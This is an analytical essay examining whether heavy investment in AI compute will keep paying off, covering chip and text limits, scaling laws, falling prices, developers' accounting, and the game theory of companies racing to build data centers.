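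Other evidence supports him on the long-run trend. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It forecast that GPUs of the present kind will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, when transistors approach the size of a silicon atom. By then a GPU would perform between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second on 32-bit numbers, which is 1.5 to 15 times the H100's speed of about 7 × 10¹³ at that precision. (AI training mostly uses shorter numbers, which the H100 processes much faster.) The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

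Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and Together AI, disagrees with Dettmers about the near future. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers leave much of their present chips' capacity unused and could gain another factor of ten by designing software and hardware together. He also points out that finished models were trained on older hardware, because training takes time and the newest clusters have not yet produced any models. Stargate's newer chips, which provide about 70% more computing power per gigawatt than Abilene's, fit his view better than the claim that GPUs have stopped improving.

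But developers can gain a factor of ten from better utilization only once, and with training compute growing fivefold a year, that would cover about 17 months of growth. The further improvement in chips that Epoch AI's forecast allows is also a one-time gain. So the premise that better chips cannot sustain the present pace looks sound, even if Dettmers is wrong about how soon they stop improving. Most of the growth has to come from buying more chips.

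### How much human text is left

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says that a typical language model learns from about 30 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds around 300 trillion tokens of good public text. Developers could run out of new text between 2026 and 2032, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*.

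The scaling law gives a similar date. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best use of ten times the compute requires 3.5 times the text. The optimal amount of text therefore rises from 30 trillion tokens to 300 trillion when compute grows roughly 70-fold, which takes a little over two and a half years at fivefold annual growth.

If developers can add parameters but no more text, the formula predicts a plateau of a kind, because the part of the error that comes from limited text stops shrinking however large the model gets. On the original fit, that part is about 0.07 at 30 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion.

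This applies to models that learn by predicting human text, but models can also learn from other kinds of data. LeCun notes that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model has from text. He uses the comparison to argue that scaling language models will never produce human-level AI, but it also means that text is a small part of the world's data.

Models can also learn from their own attempts at a task, which doesn't use up human text. *Will scaling work?* describes the process for a model that already succeeds occasionally. If the model solves a problem once in 100 tries, developers can reward the successful attempt. With more training it may succeed 10 times in 100, then 90, and the developers move on to harder problems. *The Great Intelligence Plateau* warns of "model collapse", in which models trained too heavily on AI-written text become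 dull and repetitive. Checking the answers first should reduce this danger, since failed attempts earn no reward.

The method works best where someone can check an answer quickly. The Korea Times piece observes that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where feedback is fast and right answers are clear, but expects much less in work such as curing cancer, where results come slowly. Understanding AI's article raises a similar doubt about the Riemann proof, suggesting that the ability behind it may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. If so, the shortage of text could bring a plateau in some kinds of work while others keep advancing, which is a narrower claim than the usual plateau argument and harder to dismiss.

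### Why the money would have to stop

There is good evidence that returns to compute diminish and that chips have limits. There is also good evidence that the supply of text is a limit, at least for models that learn mainly from text. But a company with enough money can keep buying more chips, so these limits don't show that progress will stall soon unless there is also a reason for the money to stop.

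Marcus argued in the Financial Times in June 2026 that developers all use much the same methods, so none of them has a lasting technical advantage and they compete on price while their costs keep rising. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports that he compared the business to airlines, which have high expenses and small margins and depend on outside suppliers for equipment. He also warned that most chips lose value as better ones appear, unlike the railroads that optimists cite.

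By November, Marcus was making a different claim from his earlier one about Stargate. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted that models may be improving, but suggested that they may not be improving fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That could be true even if AI never plateaued. He also admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

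Three days later, as technology stocks fell, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?* that the AI bubble seemed to have popped. He gave two main reasons. Nvidia had been financing many of its customers, and its interim chief executive was expected to reduce this after Jensen Huang's departure. Nvidia also could not keep selling chips forever to companies that make no profit from them. The first reason may already be out of date, since by December 1 Lovely was discussing Huang's return. The second depends on whether the buyers begin to profit from the chips.

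*The Great Intelligence Plateau* cites Concorde, the supersonic airliner, as a precedent. Concorde flew for 27 years, so the technology worked, but it never earned back its development cost, and supersonic travel did not spread. AI could level off in the same way if developers know how to build a better model but nobody is willing to pay for it.

Whether that happens depends on what customers are paying for. According to the essay, OpenAI's revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to $20 billion by the end of 2025. Its author attributes the growth to people finding uses for existing models. If so, revenue could keep rising even as the case for funding larger models weakens. But if customers are paying because the models keep getting better, revenue from each new model helps fund the next, and the plateau argument loses its most important premise.

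## The case that investment will keep paying

People who expect investment in AI to keep paying off mostly accept that returns to compute diminish. They argue that customers pay for the work a model does, not for its low prediction error, and that the value of this work may rise faster than the cost of improving the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that a model's advice to restart a broken Mac is worth a dollar or a few cents, while its advice to a drug company about which part of a molecule to move could be worth tens of millions of dollars.

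### Diminishing returns were in the forecast

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's large new model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that three leading developers were seeing diminishing returns. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib, thought this fitted his own doubts. He argued that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not even double their knowledge of economics by reading 100 more.

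Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied in the comments that returns in AI had diminished from the start, that researchers had measured how fast, and that developers used those measurements to design their models. A model that did worse than the known scaling laws predict would be news, and Branwen's *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* defines the problem that way.

Under the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute should lower the loss from about 1.97 to about 1.92. A model that reached 1.92 would match the formula's prediction, even if the gain looks small. If the loss stopped at 1.95, there would be a problem with either the training run or the formula.

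Branwen added that the rumors about Orion were too vague to show which kind of failure had occurred, if any. The training run might have broken down, or the model might have trained normally but predicted text worse than it should. The increase in compute might also have been too small to impress anyone. Earlier GPT generations had made far larger increases, so a successor with only ten times GPT-4's compute would look like a modest improvement.

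The model might also have predicted text as well as expected without becoming more useful, which could have made it a bad investment. Branwen's test would not detect that failure, because the scaling law predicts a model's error, not its revenue.

### Altman's three observations

Sam Altman tried to connect scaling to economic value in *Three Observations*, an essay he published in February 2025, less than three weeks after the launch of Stargate. He made these claims:

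1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. The social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential".

He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

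People who expect a plateau rely on the same logarithmic relationship between resources and intelligence. Suppose intelligence rises by one unit each time resources grow tenfold. If each unit multiplies value by eight, ten times the spending brings in only eight times the return, and investment gets less attractive with every step. If each unit multiplies value by 12, investment gets more attractive with every step, even though the returns in intelligence still diminish. The break-even multiple is ten, and Altman claims that the multiple keeps rising.

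The lack of a unit for intelligence matters little, because Altman's argument reduces to the claim that value grows faster than spending. He gives no data for this, and it cannot stay true for many steps. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, while Patel puts the wages of all the world's workers at around $50 trillion a year. If each step multiplied revenue by ten, OpenAI's revenue would exceed that total at the fourth step.

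The closest thing to a test comes from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), who reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's compute grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Annualized revenue grew tenfold over the same period, from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue therefore grew at almost exactly the break-even rate, with no sign of the multiple rising. Growth was probably slightly below break-even per unit of calculation, because a gigawatt of newer chips does more computing.

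But these figures can't isolate the value of more capable models. Extra chips let OpenAI serve more people with the same model, and the company may have bought chips because demand was already growing. Revenue also excludes any value users get beyond what they pay.

### How fast prices have fallen

Altman supported his price claim with a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o at $7.50, a fivefold drop. A 150-fold drop roughly fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost $0.26. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4 at competition mathematics but scored lower on the broad MMLU exam.

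Even so, the price of matching GPT-4's score on the MMLU exam did fall about tenfold a year. In May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched that score at $2.19 per million tokens, a seventeenth of GPT-4's price. By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had beaten it at $0.18. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, though the steepest declines were the most recent and may not last.

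Prices per token can mislead, because a reasoning model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running whole tests, multiplying the tokens each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. It then fits cost against score and date, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. The software engineering estimate used only 21 data points, too few to rule out no decline.

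List prices have fallen much more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and the price of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. This is compatible with Altman's claim, which is about the price of a fixed level of capability. The models within each tier keep improving, so a customer who buys the economy model every year pays a moderately lower price for a much better model.

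| What the price covers | Annual fall | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A token from a model with a given test score | 9 to 900 times | Epoch AI |
| A whole test at a given score | 5 to 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The same for open-weight models, excluding cheaper hardware | about 3 times | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A token from an economy model | 1.9 times | Du |
| A token from a mid-tier model | 1.6 times | Du |

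A skeptic could say that developers are selling below cost to win customers. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares them to Amazon, which started with low prices but eventually had to make a profit. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them, and the companies that host them have less reason to sell at a loss. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a 1.3-fold annual decline to better hardware and a 3.2-fold decline to better algorithms (plausible range 1.5 to 6.8), or about fourfold a year combined. So subsidies and competition may explain part of the tenfold fall Altman described, but not most of it.

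Developers also achieve some of the decline by spending more on training first, so low prices are partly a result of the investment they are supposed to justify. According to the same paper, cutting the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

Prices were still falling quickly in mid-2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, its flagship from 11 weeks earlier. Luna cost a fifth as much per token and, by OpenAI's figures, did better on 7 of 10 tests of professional work and multi-step tasks. It did worse on 14 of the 23 tests overall, and was about half as accurate at recalling details from long texts. Three weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by another 80% (OpenAI, *Building abundant intelligence*, 2026). For work that Luna does as well as GPT-5.5, the price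 per token fell 96% in about 14 weeks.

Whether this helps investors depends on how customers respond. If the price of a task falls to a tenth, the seller earns more only if customers buy more than ten times as much. Customers may also spend the savings on better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on new models had stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. But this is what testers spend, which is only weak evidence of what ordinary customers spend.

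Falling prices are bad for the owner of a finished model. If rivals can match the model for a fraction of the price within a year, the owner has to earn back its cost quickly.

### Amodei's model-by-model accounts

Amodei thinks that models earn back their cost, but that this doesn't show in company accounts. He illustrated this on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025 with invented round numbers, which Dubach quotes at length in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. In the example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. Also in 2024, the company trains a second model for $1 billion, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and so on. Each model earns twice what it cost, but the company's losses grow tenfold a year.

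The first three rows below are Amodei's. The others extend his example by a year.

| Year | Revenue from the last model | Cost of training the next | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026, if costs keep growing | $20 billion | $100 billion | −$80 billion |
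| 2026, if costs stop growing | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |
| 2026, if the new model is no better | $2 billion | $1 billion | +$1 billion |

The company loses money whenever its training bill grows by a larger multiple than each model earns back. In this example, the bill grows tenfold and each model earns back twice its cost. Training compute is actually rising fivefold a year on chips that get about 1.4 times cheaper, so real bills grow more slowly, by about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, each model would have to bring in about 3.6 times its cost for the company to break even.

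In the year the training bill stops growing, the $10 billion model brings in $20 billion and its successor also costs $10 billion. The company makes a $10 billion profit, enough to cover the $8.9 billion it has lost since 2023.

Amodei also described a worse outcome, in which models stop improving. If the $10 billion model earns only $2 billion, as its predecessor did, the company goes back to training $1 billion models and makes a profit of $1 billion a year. It then needs about nine years to recover its losses. Each new model costs ten times as much as the last, so the loss on one failed model exceeds the profits from all the earlier ones.

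So AI companies make their profits when spending levels off, provided customers still value the last model. Investment in AI could therefore pay off even while progress slows.

The August version leaves out the cost of running models. Amodei included it when he spoke with Patel. In that version, a model that costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run brings in $4 billion, a profit of $2 billion, while the company spends $10 billion on the next model. He expects the growth in training costs to end because compute is growing about threefold a year and no economy can keep up with that rate.

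He also thinks diminishing returns will help companies make money. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half goes to training, and the other half supports $150 billion in revenue. Moving another $20 billion into training would give the company 1.4 times the training compute, which under the re-estimated scaling law removes about 6% of the reducible loss. The same $20 billion could support $60 billion in revenue if there is enough demand. So the company has good reason not to put everything into the next model, and it can keep some of what the current one earns.

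Patel objected that a developer can charge a high price only while its model is better than the alternatives. A developer that stopped training new models, he said, would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. Amodei replied that AI would resemble cloud computing, where high costs of entry leave three or four companies with modest but positive profits. Dubach raises a problem similar to Patel's: if an open-weight model matches a $10 billion model six months later, the expected revenue may never arrive.

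The forum post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* argues that if funding stopped for the whole industry, no company could afford to train a better model, so existing models would not become outdated and their owners could keep selling them. This seems right, but it wouldn't protect investors in a company that ran out of money while its rivals didn't.

Outside estimates suggest that GPT-5 did not pay for itself. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. Inference used up roughly $4 billion of that. The remaining $2 billion was less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. The researchers don't conclude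 that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because some of the research will help later models and good models attract funding.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a model's cost. Final training runs made up only an estimated tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, so a model that earned back twice the cost of its final run would cover about a fifth of that spending. Still, losses have not grown at the tenfold yearly rate in Amodei's example. Sacra, an investment research site, puts Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $1.26 billion.

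### Sales pitches and the meaning of value

Altman and Amodei both have a financial interest in being believed. Altman's essay came out while OpenAI was seeking hundreds of billions of dollars for Stargate. Amodei's interview with Patel appeared around the time of a fundraise in which Anthropic said its revenue had grown tenfold in each of the past three years (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios, investors widely expect both companies to go public.

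That is a reason to look for outside evidence, which some of their claims have. Independent researchers have measured the fall in prices, and Branwen had no company to promote when he made his argument about the forecast curve. Much less outside evidence supports the claims investors care about most, that value grows faster than spending and that each model repays its full cost.

A more serious objection is that Altman's claim doesn't define "value", so almost any outcome would fit it. One possible defense is Sinha and colleagues' calculation that small gains in accuracy let models finish much longer tasks. But suppose ten times the compute cut the errors at each step by a third, in line with reducible loss. Models could then finish tasks only 50% longer, and those tasks would have to be worth ten times as much for value to keep pace with spending.

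OpenAI's July statement offers a more useful definition: the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and human oversight. Suppose a model costs $1 per attempt at a job and succeeds half the time, and an employee checks each attempt for $20 and catches every mistake. Each finished job then costs $42 on average. To the same customer, a model that succeeds 90% of the time would be worth up to about $18 per attempt, and one that succeeds 99% of the time about $22, only $4 more. But if 99% is good enough for the customer to stop checking, the model is worth nearly $42 per attempt, minus the cost of the occasional mistake.

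On this definition, value can jump when a model crosses a threshold and then hardly rise until the next one. Amodei accepts that something like this has happened with chatbots. He told Patel that making them smarter no longer helps the average consumer very much, though he expects better models to open up other uses. Hao and Merrill assume that what customers will pay rises at most in proportion to quality, which would rule out such jumps.

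Amodei plans for the possibility that Anthropic's rapid growth won't continue. He told Patel that if revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue then came in at $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. He said he buys less compute than that and accepts that Anthropic may have to turn customers away.

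## What large spending reveals when rivals are racing

Some people think optimists and skeptics both infer too much from AI spending. If each company builds because its rivals do, it would build at much the same pace whether returns were strong or weak, so its spending would be poor evidence for or against a plateau.

Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes a hypothetical person who is certain that AI will change the world as much as the internet did, and who controls the only AI company. According to the essay, this person would build slowly. They would earn some revenue first, see how the liquid cooling performs, and avoid committing to several years of construction while models and chips are still changing. Real companies hurry because they have competitors. When Microsoft builds more, Amazon has a reason to match it, and smaller companies fear that the giants will buy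 up all the land and power. So someone can believe in AI and still think that companies are building too fast.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to build a large data center or hold back. The payoffs below are invented profits in billions of dollars.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 50 each | 10 for the company, 80 for the rival |
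| Company builds | 80 for the company, 10 for the rival | 20 each |

Building earns a company 80 instead of 50 if its rival holds back, and 20 instead of 10 if its rival builds. Building is better either way, so both companies build and earn 20 each, even though they would earn 50 each if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They have studied similar contests in work on patent races since at least 1979, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) extends that work to AI.

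Suppose AI turns out to be less profitable, and every company that builds earns $5 billion less. Building then earns $75 billion or $15 billion, which still beats $50 billion or $10 billion, so both companies still build. Their behavior changes only when the shortfall passes $10 billion, because a company whose rival is building then does better to hold back. Neither company builds once the shortfall passes $30 billion. An observer who sees both building can tell that the shortfall is below $10 billion, but not whether it is zero or $9 billion.

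The outcome of the game depends heavily on how badly a company does when it falls behind. If the company that fell behind could copy the leader cheaply and earn 30 instead of 10, each company would hold back whenever its rival built, and only one would build. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that falling behind is costly. In their model of the industry, customers care how an AI model compares with its rivals, so each improvement by one company makes the others' models less valuable. Companies then have to keep investing just to hold their place, which Zhang and Zhang call the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is.

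But companies do copy their rivals. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that a follower can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip many of the failed experiments. It can also train on the leader's output. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. The pressure to race weakens as such copying gets cheaper.

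Real companies also face this choice repeatedly, which can help them hold back. Suppose each company holds back but promises to build in every later round if the other ever builds. A company that breaks this truce earns 80 once and then 20 a round, instead of 50 a round. Keeping the truce is worthwhile if companies value the next round at least half as much as the current one. This is a serious objection to treating the race as inevitable, but AI companies would struggle to keep such a truce. A data center takes a year or two to build, so retaliation is slow, and a company that gets far enough ahead may never have to face it. An explicit agreement to build less could also break antitrust law.

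Theorists have found conditions under which competing AI companies would slow down. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), equally advanced firms both pause while their capabilities are only a little above a safety threshold, but race when far above it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, that Anthropic has called for slower development but won't slow down alone.

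### How much an observer can learn

Call returns strong if a company would find the spending worthwhile even without rivals, and weak if it would not. Suppose that companies build with probability 0.95 when returns are strong and 0.80 when they are weak, because of the race. An observer who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely then sees a company build. By Bayes' rule, the probability that returns are strong becomes

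(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The observer's probability has risen from 50% to 54%. If the company had held back, the same calculation would have used 0.05 and 0.20, and the probability would have fallen to 20%. So in a race, a company that stops building provides much more information than one that continues.

The table shows the results of other assumptions about how companies behave when returns are weak. The chance that they build when returns are strong stays at 95%.

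| Chance of building if returns are weak | Probability of strong returns if the company builds | Probability of strong returns if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |

A company without rivals might belong in the first row. For such a company, heavy spending would be reasonable evidence that returns were strong.

In a race, each company builds partly because the others do, so seeing four companies build is weaker evidence than four independent decisions to build, which would raise the probability to 67%. It may be little stronger than the evidence from one company.

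All these probabilities are invented, and a critic could say that 80% is too high because investors would punish a company for wasting money. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on October 29, 2026, after disappointing results that included heavy AI spending. But *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, describes investors as worried both that companies will overspend and that they will fall behind by spending too little. In the same results announcement, Alphabet's finance chief said that capital expenditure would rise significantly in 2027.

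### What executives have said about the two risks

Several executives have said they would rather spend too much than too little. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects many of their statements with dates. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He added that the company could find other uses for infrastructure it turned out not to need. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he was still defending the spending in February 2026, when more people had begun to doubt that it could ever pay off.

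Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that building too slowly was a higher risk. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, the company would be poorly positioned for what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

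Zuckerberg's argument doesn't require him to think superintelligence is likely. If lacking computing capacity when it was needed would cost Meta $2 trillion (an invented figure), then spending $200 billion to avoid that is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing the capacity is above 10%. So someone who thought returns would probably disappoint could still approve the spending.

NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*, a syndicated report, quotes Zuckerberg recalling in October 2026 a check for "$100 billion or $200 billion" that Meta had to commit to in 2025. He asked Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, whether he was sure the bet would work, and Wang could not promise it. Susan Li, the finance chief, warned more than once that failure would be enormously expensive. Meta has since released a model that it considers level with those of OpenAI and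 Anthropic. That model is better evidence of whether the bet is paying off than the size of the check.

In November 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same comparison as Pichai, writing that too little computing power was a more significant and more likely risk for OpenAI than too much, according to *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025). By September 2026, he was confident that OpenAI could use its own capacity profitably but concerned about new cloud companies that promise huge amounts of compute without the revenue or a buyer to support it, according to remarks quoted by Kiplinger.

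Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives more weight to the danger of overspending. In December 2025 he said that competition pressures companies to push things, and that some were taking too much risk. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, denies that the spending is a gamble. In April 2026 he said Amazon's investment of about $200 billion that year was not "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to buying capacity.

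Jassy's explanation accounts for a cloud company's spending better than a race does, and signed contracts are better evidence of demand than a chief executive's hopes. But Amazon's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which are racing each other. Their contracts make Amazon's spending depend partly on that race, even if Amazon builds only what customers have ordered.

These executives all have reasons to defend money they have already committed, so their statements are better evidence of how they make decisions than of what their spending will earn. Pichai, Zuckerberg and Altman all describe a rule under which they would spend heavily even if they were unsure about returns. This supports a fairly high estimate of the chance that they would build in the weak case.

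### What governments add

A government that treats AI as a national contest gives companies reasons to build that have nothing to do with customers. When OpenAI announced Stargate, it said the project would secure American leadership in AI. Amodei said in December 2025 that AI companies needed to compete with "authoritarian adversaries" as well as with each other. If this pressure raised the chance that a company would build in the weak case from 80% to 90%, seeing a company build would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to only 51%.

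National rivalry also makes it harder for companies to agree to build less, because an agreement among all American developers would not bind Chinese ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that its model of two firms may also describe the United States and China. If so, each government would face the same choice as the companies.

Politics also inflates the announcements. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Zuckerberg told Trump that Meta would spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. Later that evening, an open microphone caught him telling the president, "I wasn't sure which number you wanted to go with." Li then explained that the figure covered all of Meta's US spending, including staff and other operations, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta's Higher Spending In Pursuit of AI Payoff Shakes Investors*. A pledge made in that setting is weaker evidence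 than money already spent.

### Reasons to build that fit either outcome

Companies also need data centers to serve the customers they already have. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October 2026 that demand for its cloud services still exceeded supply, according to Chittum. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in June that there would not be enough compute in the world to meet all the demand. The same customers are also using more compute. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, says in *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that Box's first AI feature used 5,000 to 20,000 tokens on a task, while its latest agents might use 1 million to 5 million.

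This demand is good for data center owners, but it is mainly evidence about existing models and could keep growing even if AI stopped improving.

Companies also have to book computing capacity long before they know how much they will need. Amodei puts the lag at a year or two. Anthropic links its 2026 revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Because land, power and chips are scarce, a company that waits for better information may lose the capacity to a rival.

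Because data centers take so long to plan and build, current spending reflects past expectations. Most of those opening in late 2026 result from decisions made in 2024 or 2025. If developers discovered this month that larger models were no longer worth the cost, construction under existing contracts could continue for another year or two. A sudden breakthrough would also take some time to result in finished buildings.

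Companies build some capacity without knowing whether they will need it. Smith reports that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup data center capacity in case new products or research required it. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that Meta should "front-load" its building, because it could use any excess in its advertising business or sell it. Such capacity works like a financial option. The buyer pays now for the ability to act later, and the option becomes more valuable as the future becomes less certain. A company with no idea whether returns will be strong may have more reason to buy it than one confident they will be modest.

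Being able to reuse a data center also makes companies less afraid of overspending, so more of them join the race. But this protects a company best when it is the only one with excess capacity. If every developer had too much at once, they would all be trying to sell it in the same market.

### How developers divide their compute

Rivalry better explains how much developers spend than what they spend it on. A developer that wants to beat its rivals still has to choose between larger training runs, more experiments and more users, and that choice depends partly on which it thinks will work.

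Outsiders have only a few estimates of the division:

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about three quarters | about a quarter | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | at most 38% for paying customers | Outside estimate; company filing |
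| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66%, including internal use | at most 27% for paying customers and 7% for free users | Tom's Hardware, from company filing |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which combines an outside estimate with the company's own accounts. All the figures are in dollars, not calculations. They are also less comparable than they look, because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and does not plan it by individual workload.

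OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs, according to Denain and Wu's March 2026 article for Epoch AI. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference that year, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, so final runs made up about 7% of its total compute spending.

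Denain and Wu checked whether other companies followed the same pattern. They took two Chinese developers' spending on research and development compute from their stock market filings, then estimated how much of it went to final runs. They divided the calculations each run required by the chips' probable speed to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs came to 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if a video model whose training compute is particularly uncertain is excluded. The pattern seems to hold across companies of very different sizes, though the sample is only three companies.

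How Anthropic divides its compute reveals more than its total budget. The company says customers want more than it can serve, yet it uses most of its compute for research. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on compute for paying customers and earned $16.3 billion in revenue, almost $7 for every dollar spent. Additional compute would probably have earned less than that average, but Anthropic was still turning down a lot of money. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of compute in research above the revenue it would earn from customers.

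That is evidence that Anthropic expects its research to pay. But Gan notes that Anthropic values research partly as a way to stay ahead of rivals. Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way, since Anthropic states there that it will lose to its competitors if it fails to automate AI research. A developer could reasonably put most of its compute into small improvements if it expected customers to leave for whoever made them first.

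### Spending that would be more informative

A much larger single training run would be better evidence than a larger data center that a developer expects gains from scale. A developer might build a data center to serve today's customers or hold capacity in reserve, but neither purpose would lead it to tie up its best chips for months in one run. A developer under pressure from rivals could also compete in other ways, such as running more experiments or letting its models reason for longer. If it still chose a run ten times the size of the last one, it would presumably expect scale to improve its models more than those alternatives would.

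A company can spend more on compute overall while using less to train its newest model. OpenAI's compute budget for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but its final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that a larger run would have taken more time, and that OpenAI was probably under too much market pressure to wait. If so, the race made the run smaller, and its size isn't necessarily a sign that scale had stopped working. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and whether it does is a better test of OpenAI's belief in scale than the size of its budget.

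A cancelled training run would be informative if the developer stopped because smaller runs fell short of the scaling law. But developers may stop or delay a run for other reasons. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Cancelled buildings are even harder to interpret because another company may take the site, as Microsoft did when OpenAI withdrew from the expansion at Abilene. The clearest warning of a plateau would be several developers abandoning large runs for technical reasons while they still had the chips and money to finish them.

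A company's willingness to rent out computing capacity shows how much it values that capacity for its own use. SpaceX, for example, rents capacity to Anthropic while training its own Grok 5 model. A company that thought every chip was vital to winning the race would be very unlikely to rent so many to a competitor. SpaceX apparently expects to earn more from the rent than from using the capacity itself, at least for now. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to the filing excerpted by Willison. SpaceX could therefore take the chips back if its plans changed.

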